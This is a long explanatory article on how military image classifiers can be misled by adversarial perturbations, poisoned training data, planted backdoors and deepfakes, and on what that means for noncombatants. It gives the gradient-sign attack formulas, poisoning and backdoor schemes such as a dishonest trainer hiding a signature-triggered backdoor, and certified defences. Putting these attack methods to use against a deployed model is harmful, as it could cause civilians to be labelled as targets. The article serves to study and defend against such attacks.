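# Deepfakes, poisoned training data and the misclassification of noncombatants by AI

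## How classifiers are misled and who can be harmed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of labels, such as "bus" or "bicycle". Armed forces use classifiers to sort pictures from drones, satellites and cameras, and some of the output informs decisions about what to attack. People who want a classifier to fail can try to alter the picture, supply a fabricated one (a deepfake), or corrupt the examples from which the program learns. Whether any of this could lead a military system to label protected people as targets depends a good deal on the system and the manipulation. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Similarly, an attack that works on one kind may not work on another.

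### From labelled examples to a score

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A classifier is a long formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the pixel numbers into a score for each label. Developers set the parameters by training the classifier on pictures that people have labelled. A training procedure compares the formula's scores with the labels and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch. Nobody specifies what a bus looks like, so the parameters encode whatever patterns in the examples helped to reduce the mismatch. These may include both the shape of a bus and the grey road under most of the buses.

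Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a photograph the raw scores 2.0 for "bus", 1.0 for "lorry" and 0.1 for "tram". A standard step called the softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The three scores become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A score of 0.66 need not mean that the label is right 66 times in 100, even though the scores look like probabilities. They add up to one whatever the picture shows, so even a photograph of a cow is scored only as "bus", "lorry" or "tram". Likewise, a classifier that has no "surrendering soldier" label cannot give that label to any picture.

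The surrounding software usually acts only when a score passes a threshold, and whoever sets the threshold chooses between two kinds of mistake. In an invented example, a packing plant has 1,000 oranges, 50 of them mouldy, and a machine diverts any orange that scores above the threshold for "mouldy". With the threshold at 0.5, the machine diverts 45 of the mouldy oranges and 95 of the 950 sound ones. With the threshold at 0.9, it diverts only 10 sound oranges but also only 30 mouldy ones, so it misses 20 mouldy oranges instead of 5. At the lower threshold, the classifier was right about 90% of the oranges in each group, yet about two thirds of those it diverted were sound. This happens when the thing sought is rare, as fighters are in most populations.

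An object detector locates things as well as labelling them. It proposes many rectangles, called bounding boxes, across the picture, scores the contents of each, and discards the low-scoring and duplicate ones. So it can fail in ways that a plain classifier cannot, for instance by drawing no box around a person or drawing one around a shadow.

### One photograph, from collection to decision

Imagine that a farmer posts a photograph of a pickup truck on a public website. A contractor collects it along with a few hundred thousand others, and an annotator draws a box around the truck and picks "civilian vehicle" from a menu. Training on the photograph shifts the model's parameters very slightly. The photograph is then no longer needed, and its influence remains only in the parameters. The developers test the model on pictures they had held back from training, and the army installs it. Months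 later, a drone sends a frame showing a different pickup. The model draws a box around the truck and returns its scores, which other software combines with other information. An analyst sees an entry on a screen with a confidence level beside it, and a commander decides what to do.

Data poisoning occurs at the beginning of this chain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) describes an attacker who inserts or modifies training samples. In the crude version, the attacker also controls the labels and can label the farmer's truck "armed vehicle". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can manipulate only the pictures, so a check for wrong labels may find nothing. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a chosen pattern, the trigger, in some training pictures and later arranges for it to appear in a picture the model classifies in use. Before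 then, the model can pass its ordinary tests because the test pictures do not contain the trigger.

Because poisoning happens so early, the people it affects may never see the corrupted material, only its effects on the output of a tool they trust. Hershkovitz (2026) stresses this point in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, and adds that the attacker need not always break into anything, since it may be enough to leave corrupted material where developers of future systems are likely to collect it. This explains how the data could get into a training set, but only experiments can show whether it then changes a given model in the way the attacker wanted.

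Adversarial examples are used against a model after it has been trained. The attacker changes a new image, or the scene in front of the camera, so that the model returns the wrong label. The change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is visible, but a passer-by would probably take it for decoration. NIST traces work on adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, and efficient methods against neural networks to 2013.

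Deepfakes also arrive at this late stage. Unlike an adversarial example, which typically causes the model to mislabel a real scene, a deepfake shows a false scene that the model may label correctly. "Tank" is the right label for a fabricated photograph of a tank. A test of the classifier's accuracy would record no error, and making the classifier more resistant to small changes in an image would not help, because the problem is where the picture came from.

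Most talk of deepfakes concerns the ones that people make to fool other people, and Hershkovitz files them with propaganda and fake accounts as manipulations that work only if somebody looks at them. For a deepfake to mislead a machine, the machine's operators must be feeding it material from places where fakes circulate. Some apparently do. In a policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch a system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial platform, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which can likewise take in social media posts alongside satellite and radar data. A fabricated post would come in by the same door as a genuine one. These descriptions establish that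 there is an opening, which is less than showing that a fake has passed through it and on to a target list. (If a developer gathers the same fabricated picture into a training set, it does its damage as poisoned data.)

### Hiding a fighter and accusing a civilian

A system that looks for fighters can produce a false negative, when it misses a real target or labels it harmless, or a false positive, when it labels a protected person or object as a target. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) uses "false positive" in this sense, for a civilian whom a system identifies as a combatant.

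Evidence that a classifier can be made to miss a fighter is poor evidence that it can be made to mistake a civilian for one, and vice versa, partly for technical reasons. A fighter who wants to hide only needs the "fighter" score to fall below the threshold. Researchers call this an untargeted attack, because any wrong label will do. When the classifier has many labels, making it label a civilian as a fighter takes a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the label and has to raise that particular score. The practical difference is larger. A fighter can change his own clothes and vehicle, but someone who wants a civilian to register as a fighter doesn't choose what the civilian wears and has to tamper with the scene, the sensor feed or the training data. Even if a printed pattern reliably hides its wearer, that doesn't show whether any pattern could make a civilian register as a fighter.

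NIST, however, regards object detectors as harder to evade than classifiers, because the attacker has to defeat many bounding boxes of different sizes at once and, in the physical world, has to do so across varying distances, angles and lighting. This argument applies to hiding an object but not to creating a false detection, which takes only one box with a high enough score.

Civilians can also be harmed even when no system labels them as targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that gives its users wrong information about whether civilians are present, so that the users misjudge the harm an attack would do. Experiments on hiding people from detectors are relevant to this danger, because a detector that misses bystanders makes a strike look safer than it is.

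A false positive can occur without an attacker. Models often fail in surroundings unlike those their developers built them for, and poor data or bias in the training set can produce the same wrong label as an attack. Anyone who blames manipulation for a particular error has to rule out these causes first.

### Who counts as a noncombatant

Noncombatants are people whom the law protects from attack: civilians who take no direct part in hostilities, medical and religious personnel, and fighters who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") because they have surrendered or are disabled by wounds or sickness. *Victim status*, by Every Casualty Counts, also lists customary rules that specifically protect relief workers, peacekeepers and journalists.

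Much of this depends on what a person does. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that a civilian who joins the fighting stays a civilian and loses protection only while participating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2006) pointed out that neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Additional Protocols define direct participation. The ICRC later issued its own guidance, which Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises. Under that guidance, an act must meet three requirements to count. It must be likely to damage the other side's military operations or capacity, or to harm protected people or property. It must cause that harm directly, in one step. It must also be linked to the conflict, meaning that the person acts for one side against the other.

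A camera is poorly suited to establishing a person's purpose. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he means to help the enemy, and a photograph could look the same in both cases.

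Surrender is similarly hard to identify because there is no agreed sign for it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier lowering a rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still or wave incoherently in pain. The ICRC notes that a person can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds, so a label that was right when the camera took the frame may be wrong by the time the weapon arrives.

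All this limits what an image classifier can achieve even when nobody attacks it. The label "combatant" in a training set often records only an annotator's guess from the picture, so a model that reproduces the label accurately is reproducing that guess. Some objects are easier to classify. Warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, which tends to show in their shape or signals. A house becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, and a picture alone is not enough to establish that.

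### Advice to a person, or a weapon that selects

A wrong label does harm only when a person or machine acts on it. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. Sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature or shape of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not contain any AI; a landmine, for example, meets the definition. Armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, typically in places without civilians and under supervision. The ICRC wants a treaty banning those designed or used to target people, and in August 2026 it again raised the danger to wounded, sick and surrendering combatants (ICRC, 2026).

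A decision-support system supplies information or proposals, and a person decides. It may flag an object in a video, predict where troops will move, or nominate and rank targets. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases (setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result). They place autonomous weapons only in the mission phase, while decision support can appear in all four. In their account, a false positive in an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something stops it, while one in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

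How much protection that person provides is open to dispute. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already shaped the choice before the human looks at it, and they criticise the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, for leaving out decision support. The ICRC has told the United Nations that well-designed decision support, properly used, may help to reduce harm to civilians. These positions are compatible. Together they mean that an experiment in which a model mislabels a picture is weaker evidence about decision support than about an autonomous weapon, because for decision support one also needs to know how often reviewers catch the mistake.

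A weapon system can switch between human and autonomous control in the middle of an operation. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" autonomy, where software takes over the final approach, in some designs only if jamming cuts the link to the operator. One example is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise training on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. The variety of the frames probably matters more than the hours, but the figure gives some idea of how limited such a weapon's training is.

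Some decision support systems hardly depend on pictures. According to journalists who interviewed intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system ranks people by patterns in their phone calls, messages, social connections and changes of address. An altered photograph would have little effect on such a ranking, but false records might change it a great deal.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

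Security researchers describe their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, starting with the attacker's aim. A claim that "AI can be fooled" means little without a threat model. NIST sorts aims into making a system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information from it. Mislabelling civilians falls in the second category, but researchers still need to specify which wrong answer the attacker wants.

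Attackers differ widely in what they can change. One may paint his own truck, another may contribute pictures to a public dataset, and a third may tamper with the source code of the training software. An experimenter who edits every pixel of a digital image is assuming a degree of control over the enemy's camera that few real adversaries have.

White-box attackers know the model and its training data fully, grey-box attackers know them partially, and black-box attackers know little or nothing about them. NIST defends white-box research as a test against the worst case, and calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. That reasoning fits a commercial online service, where anyone can submit pictures and read the labels, better than a military classifier, because an enemy normally has no way to send it pictures and see the scores. The enemy is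 left with a transfer attack, which means building an adversarial example on a different model and hoping that it works on the hidden one. The chances are presumably better if the military model was built from a publicly available one, and NIST observes that organisations increasingly build on such pre-trained models.

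## What mathematics shows about small changes

An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can calculate which small changes to a picture will most affect its label. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra for the simplest kind of classifier, and much of it carries over to larger ones. Mathematicians have also proved limits on what an attacker can achieve, some for altered pictures and some for altered training data. Each limit holds only under the conditions its proof assumes.

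### Many small pushes in the same direction

Consider a classifier that multiplies each number in a picture by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Call the numbers x₁ to xₙ and the weights w₁ to wₙ, and let the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ measure how far the label "lorry" is ahead of "bus". If an attacker adds a small amount to each number, the sum moves by each amount times its weight. Now suppose that no number may change by more than ε (epsilon). The largest movement towards "lorry" comes from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, because then no two changes cancel. The sum moves by

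ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the bars mean the size of a weight without its sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote this total as εmn, with m for the average size of a weight. They reasoned that digital images often record brightness in only 255 steps, so a sensible classifier ought to ignore any change smaller than one step. A classifier of this kind cannot ignore it, because the total grows with n even though no single number changes by more than ε.

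A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in experiments, holds 150,528 numbers, which software usually scales to between 0 and 1. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 2/255, or two brightness steps, the change to each number moves the sum by about 0.000008. When all the changes move the sum in the same direction, they add up to 1.18. In the earlier example, the photograph scored 2.0 for "bus" and 1.0 for "lorry", so a shift of that size in the gap would put "lorry" ahead.

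If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, nearly all of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by only 0.003. The ratio between the two figures is the square root of n, here 388. When the weights are all the same size, that size does not affect the ratio, which doubles when the picture has four times as many pixels. So a classifier that labels grainy pictures well may still fail when a picture is deliberately changed by no more than the grain would change it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on randomly disturbed pictures still mislabelled at least 86% of their adversarial examples, against 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples.

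### From a weighted sum to a deep network

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance it behaves almost like one, with its gradient in place of the weights. The gradient is a list with one entry for each number in the picture, and each entry gives the rate at which some output rises as that number rises. Training already relies on gradients to reduce the cost J, the mismatch between the scores and the correct label. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient of the same cost with respect to the picture, and takes one step uphill:

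x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, θ (theta) is the parameters and ∇ₓJ is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. The step is exactly the most damaging change of its size for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve to get a probability, but it is an approximation for a deep network.

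The iterated form takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clip operation pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. An attacker who wants a particular label replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Making a classifier assign a chosen label, such as "combatant", therefore takes nearly the same algebra as making it miss the correct one, though it will often need a larger change. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that, with several labels, one change usually cannot align with the weights for all of them.

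They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks consist of a very large number of flat pieces joined at the edges. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but they lay on different ones. The networks were also less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, and the paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. That conclusion is fair if the assumption is that networks are linear over the distance an attack covers. It does less to weaken the argument that many small aligned pushes have a large combined effect, which only needs most of the pushes to add up. The nonlinearity also helps explain why recomputing the gradient is worthwhile.

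*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with two labels and random weights. It proves that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the label. The step's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is only about 1/√n of the picture's own length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design, where n is the number of values in the picture. For a picture of 150,528 values, 1/√n is about 1/388.

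In the proof, the network's output is at most a constant a in size, and its sign decides the label. The slope at the starting picture is at least a constant C, and it stays above or equal to two thirds of C within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far downhill therefore lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that shrink in a controlled way, and smooth components, which excludes the popular ReLU (a component that replaces negative numbers with zero). More importantly, the theorem is about networks before training. It shows that small changes to a picture can change the label even when the network has learned nothing, so bad training data cannot be the whole cause, but it provides no figure for a trained military classifier.

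### What the changes exploit

A rival explanation is that the problem lies in the pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the subject is. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. This explanation attributes the problem to features that are useful but not robust. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.02 on apples and −0.02 on pears. It identifies the fruit perfectly, but a change of 0.03 can reverse its sign. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use the texture as readily as the fruit's shape.

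To show that such features exist, they altered ordinary pictures slightly until a trained model mislabelled them, then gave each altered picture that wrong label. To a person, the result looks like a badly labelled collection in which, for example, an ordinary picture of a dog is labelled "cat". They trained a new model only on these pictures, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It could only have learned about cats from the faint alterations, so they must have contained something that is true of real cats. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the same procedure to five collections of medical images and reports that such features are widespread there too.

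If two developers train on similar pictures, their models will probably learn similar faint features, so a change that works on one may also work on the other, which is called transfer. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and that another researcher, Nakkiran, had built some that don't exploit such features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each sort is. For every model they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changed the output of the other four, they took it to be using a feature of the data. If it changed the output of those four by less than a tenth of the usual difference between genuine pictures with the two labels, they called it a bug, a blind spot of the attacked model. On a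 standard collection of small photographs, bugs made up 64.3% of the successful attacks when each number in a picture could change by at most one brightness step. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight.

So the faintest attacks are often useless against any other model, while somewhat stronger ones almost always carry over to sibling models, which share the target's design and training data. Siblings are an easy test, because a military classifier trained on secret drone footage would have much less in common with any model an enemy could build. Crawford and colleagues also tried a defence suggested by the feature account, training a model on pictures stripped of everything but robust features. At a limit of eight steps, it was right on 2.0% of attacked pictures, compared with 61.6% for a model trained on adversarial examples. They attribute the gap to faint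 features that re-emerge during training, so carefully filtering a training set probably won't remove the weakness.

Other researchers attribute the problem to how networks store what they learn. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps do little harm in ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, raising each of the 50 by 0.05 raises that feature by 0.25, although nothing in the picture justifies it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation on toy networks that store 100 features in 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.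 In a real image classifier, they could check only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only indirectly, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a real network. The feature and superposition accounts may be parts of the same explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the experimenters chose which features were robust. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer to overlap.

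The explanation most relevant to false positives is geometric. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates how many independent directions are spanned by the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a label with more than 90% confidence. For small pictures made of 3,072 numbers, an ordinary network's set extends in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one kind of thing vary in only 10 or 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills almost the whole space of images, and a picture of anything else lies just outside it. Most images in the region look like random noise to a person. For CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the region for a caption of random letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

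Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks which resist attack would have smaller regions, and found this across 18 networks. Even the most resistant had regions of about 250 dimensions. The evidence is a correlation, backed by a calculation for simple ellipsoids, so some third property could cause both. If they are right, no label is better protected than another, and in an undefended classifier with a "fighter" label, most pictures of farmers would be close to some image that the classifier confidently labels "fighter". Making that small change, however, requires setting every number in the digital image independently, which no one can do with paint or clothing.

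Gorton and Lewis say the field has no agreed explanation, and these tests have not settled the matter. The disagreement matters more for how far an attack transfers and which defences are worth building than for whether a white-box attacker can succeed.

### A guarantee for a small neighbourhood

Many defences against adversarial examples have worked only until someone tried a stronger attack. This led researchers to look for proofs that no change below a certain size can alter a given label. The best known method for large images is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take a picture, make many copies, add random noise with standard deviation s to every number in each copy, and run an ordinary classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that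 label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the original picture with a Euclidean length below

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

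The proof uses the fact that changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with s, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies labelled "bus" cannot fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the share would fall most for a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to the shift, and R is the distance at which even this classifier's answer would change. The theorem is unusually general because it assumes nothing about the underlying classifier. In practice one has to estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability but not with certainty.

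A radius of 0.64 is so small that a change spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers can alter each by less than half a brightness step. The aligned change in the linear example, at two steps per number, has a length of 3.04, nearly five times the radius. More noise gives a larger radius but also hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly labeled and certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at 3.0. The noise needed for the larger radius also cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

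An adversarial patch changes a picture by far more than any of these radii. Suppose a patch covers a 50-by-50-pixel square, about 5% of the picture, and changes each of its 7,500 numbers by 0.5. The change has a length of 43, which is 68 times the radius of 0.64. The classifier may still give the right label, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues proved that, from the two probabilities alone, no one can extend the guarantee beyond this radius in any direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that other researchers have certified regions of different shapes by changing the kind of noise, and it lists several negative results about smoothing.

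The guarantee also does not help against wholly fabricated images, because it covers only small changes to a given picture. A deepfake of a tank can receive a certificate as easily as a genuine photograph. The guarantee does not protect against the classifier's own mistakes either. If a classifier already labels a farmer with a spade as a fighter, a certificate means only that small changes to the picture will not correct the error.

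### Corrupting the training set

Poisoning is harder to analyse than altering a picture, because the attacker acts on the model only through training. He, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, write training as the minimisation of a total mismatch, L. Let D be the honest data, P the poisoned samples and H the harm the attacker wants. The attacker's problem then has two levels:

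choose P to maximise H(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D + P)

The developer solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker must choose P by predicting the result. Suppose a bakery's program learns the normal weight of a loaf by averaging its training examples, and nine accurate records list 800 grams each. An attacker who can add one false record and wants the program to learn 850 grams solves (7,200 + v)/10 = 850 and enters a loaf of 1,300 grams. No such formula exists for a deep network. Testing each candidate for P would in principle require training a new model, so attackers rely on approximations, which may fail if the developer uses a different design or different data than the attacker assumed.

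The harm H can be the model's error over all pictures, or its score for one chosen picture while everything else stays normal. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit for the overall error in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). If an attacker controls at least e/(1 + e) of the training examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below e. For e = 0.05, that share is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%.

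The reason is that the attacker can create equal evidence for both labels. Imagine 1,000 honest photographs of fruit, all labelled "ripe", 50 of which show an unusual variety. The attacker adds 50 photographs of the same variety labelled "unripe", which make up 4.8% of the new total of 1,050. The data would look exactly the same if the variety were really unripe and the attacker had added the photographs labelled "ripe". No amount of computing can distinguish the two cases, and if the model learns the wrong label, it will misclassify the whole variety, 5% of all the fruit. This is a worst case, in which nothing else in the data helps to show which label is right. With real photographs the other 950 might well help, so the theorem does not predict that poisoning 4.8% of the data will ruin a given model.

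Reducing the share of poisoned data also does not make any individual safe. The Kearns and Li limit applies to the error rate averaged over everything the model will classify, and one chosen picture hardly affects that average. If such a picture turns up once in a million, a model can get it wrong every time and still be 99.9999% accurate. To rule out that error through the limit, the developer would have to keep the poisoned share below about one in a million. The average also hides harm to small groups. If 2% of vehicles are ambulances, a classifier can mislabel every ambulance and still have an error rate of 2%.

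Voting gives a guarantee for one picture at a time. Levine and Feizi described a version called deep partition aggregation in 2020. The developer splits the training data into, say, 250 parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each sample based only on its content. One model trains on each part, and the 250 models vote on every new picture. Because an inserted sample lands in only one part, it can change at most one vote. Suppose the votes for a picture are 180 for "bus", 69 for "lorry" and 1 for "tram". At worst, each inserted sample moves one vote from "bus" to "lorry". After 55 of them the count would be 125 to 124 and "bus" would still win, so up to 55 inserted samples cannot change the result, whatever they contain, but a 56th could. If the attacker replaces existing samples instead, each replacement may affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only 27 replacements.

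Splitting the data this way reduces accuracy, because each of the 250 models would learn from only 200 of the 50,000 photographs. An attacker who can upload thousands of pictures to a public site may also easily exceed the guarantee's limit of 55. The guarantee fails too if all 250 models start from the same poisoned pre-trained model, since that one corruption could change every vote.

### When the trainer is the attacker

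Voting works only if the people who train the models are honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by altering a few insignificant digits.

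One kind of backdoor can be hidden in any classifier, as long as the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves a software update came from its maker. Someone without the key cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier behaves differently from a clean one. Collecting examples of doctored inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones. However, an inspector who could read the network's parameters might find the component.

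Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple designs, even full access to the parameters and training data is not enough to detect tampering. One design uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Both start from random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on honest data but draws those numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For random Fourier features, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer network, it is to find a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph. The proof assumes that these problems are hard, and most modern encryption relies on similar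 assumptions. The proof does not extend to the deep networks that armies would use to detect objects.

Backdoors of this kind make it harder to certify models. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers. If such a backdoor exists for that method, a trainer could deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one. Smoothing partly avoids this problem because its theorem holds for any underlying classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues analyse added noise as a remedy. This remedy works only if the user knows how large the hidden changes can be, and a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor around it.

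A buyer could also demand a mathematical proof that the supplier carried out the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. But this takes a lot of computation and does not help much when the buyer is also paying for the supplier's expertise. A buyer could retrain the delivered model a little to try to disrupt the backdoor, but there is a proof that the signature version can survive this.

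In a military setting, the threat would come from a corrupt contractor or someone with access to the training software. The theorem does not cover a stranger who uploads misleading photographs, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because statistical tests can find their traces. To use the backdoor against a civilian, the attacker would also have to alter the digital image in exactly the right way before the classifier processes it. Someone with that much control over a drone's video feed could presumably insert a fabricated frame instead. The proof does not address whether a painted mark could activate such a backdoor through a camera.

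Later work has strengthened both backdoor attacks and the defenses against them. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to neural networks whose owners have scrambled the code to protect trade secrets. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, published the same year by Goldwasser and another group of colleagues, proves that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method queries the suspect model on many related inputs and reconstructs the right answer from the outputs. It requires the true labels to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as one close to a linear function, and labels for photographs are not known to do so.

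## Laboratory experiments on altered images

In theory, small, coordinated changes to a picture can change the label a classifier gives it, and experiments measure how often this happens in trained networks. In most experiments, researchers take pictures that the classifier was not trained on and limit how much any pixel value may change. They search for the most damaging change within that limit, then report the attacked accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the pictures are unaltered.

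Most of the pictures come from a few public collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 labels. Researchers usually change each pixel by at most eight brightness steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

### From one ostrich to better searches

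Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label of their choice. They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the chosen label, adjusting the weighting until the network returned that label. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps. They report that the method worked on every picture they tried and every network they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large left 51% of the digits correctly labelled, although a person could hardly read them.

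The gradient sign method is much faster because it takes only one step. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each MNIST pixel value by at most 0.25 and made a simple classifier mislabel 99.9% of the digits and a deeper network mislabel 89.4%. People can still read digits altered this much because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. A CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 87.15% of altered pictures. Average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6% for the deeper MNIST network and 96.6% for the CIFAR-10 network, so requiring higher confidence before acting on a label would have stopped few of these errors.

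Single-step attacks work less well on large photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet when the change to each pixel is limited to between 2 and 32 brightness levels. Raising the limit apparently makes a single-step attack only a little more effective.

Iterated attacks, which make several small moves and recompute the direction after each, reduce accuracy more than a single move does. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports tests on a defended CIFAR-10 network that had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. With changes limited to eight brightness levels in every attack, accuracy fell to 56.1% after a single move, 50.0% after seven smaller moves and 45.8% after twenty. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that re-tests published defences, now lists a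 network from the same paper at 44.04% accuracy under attack.

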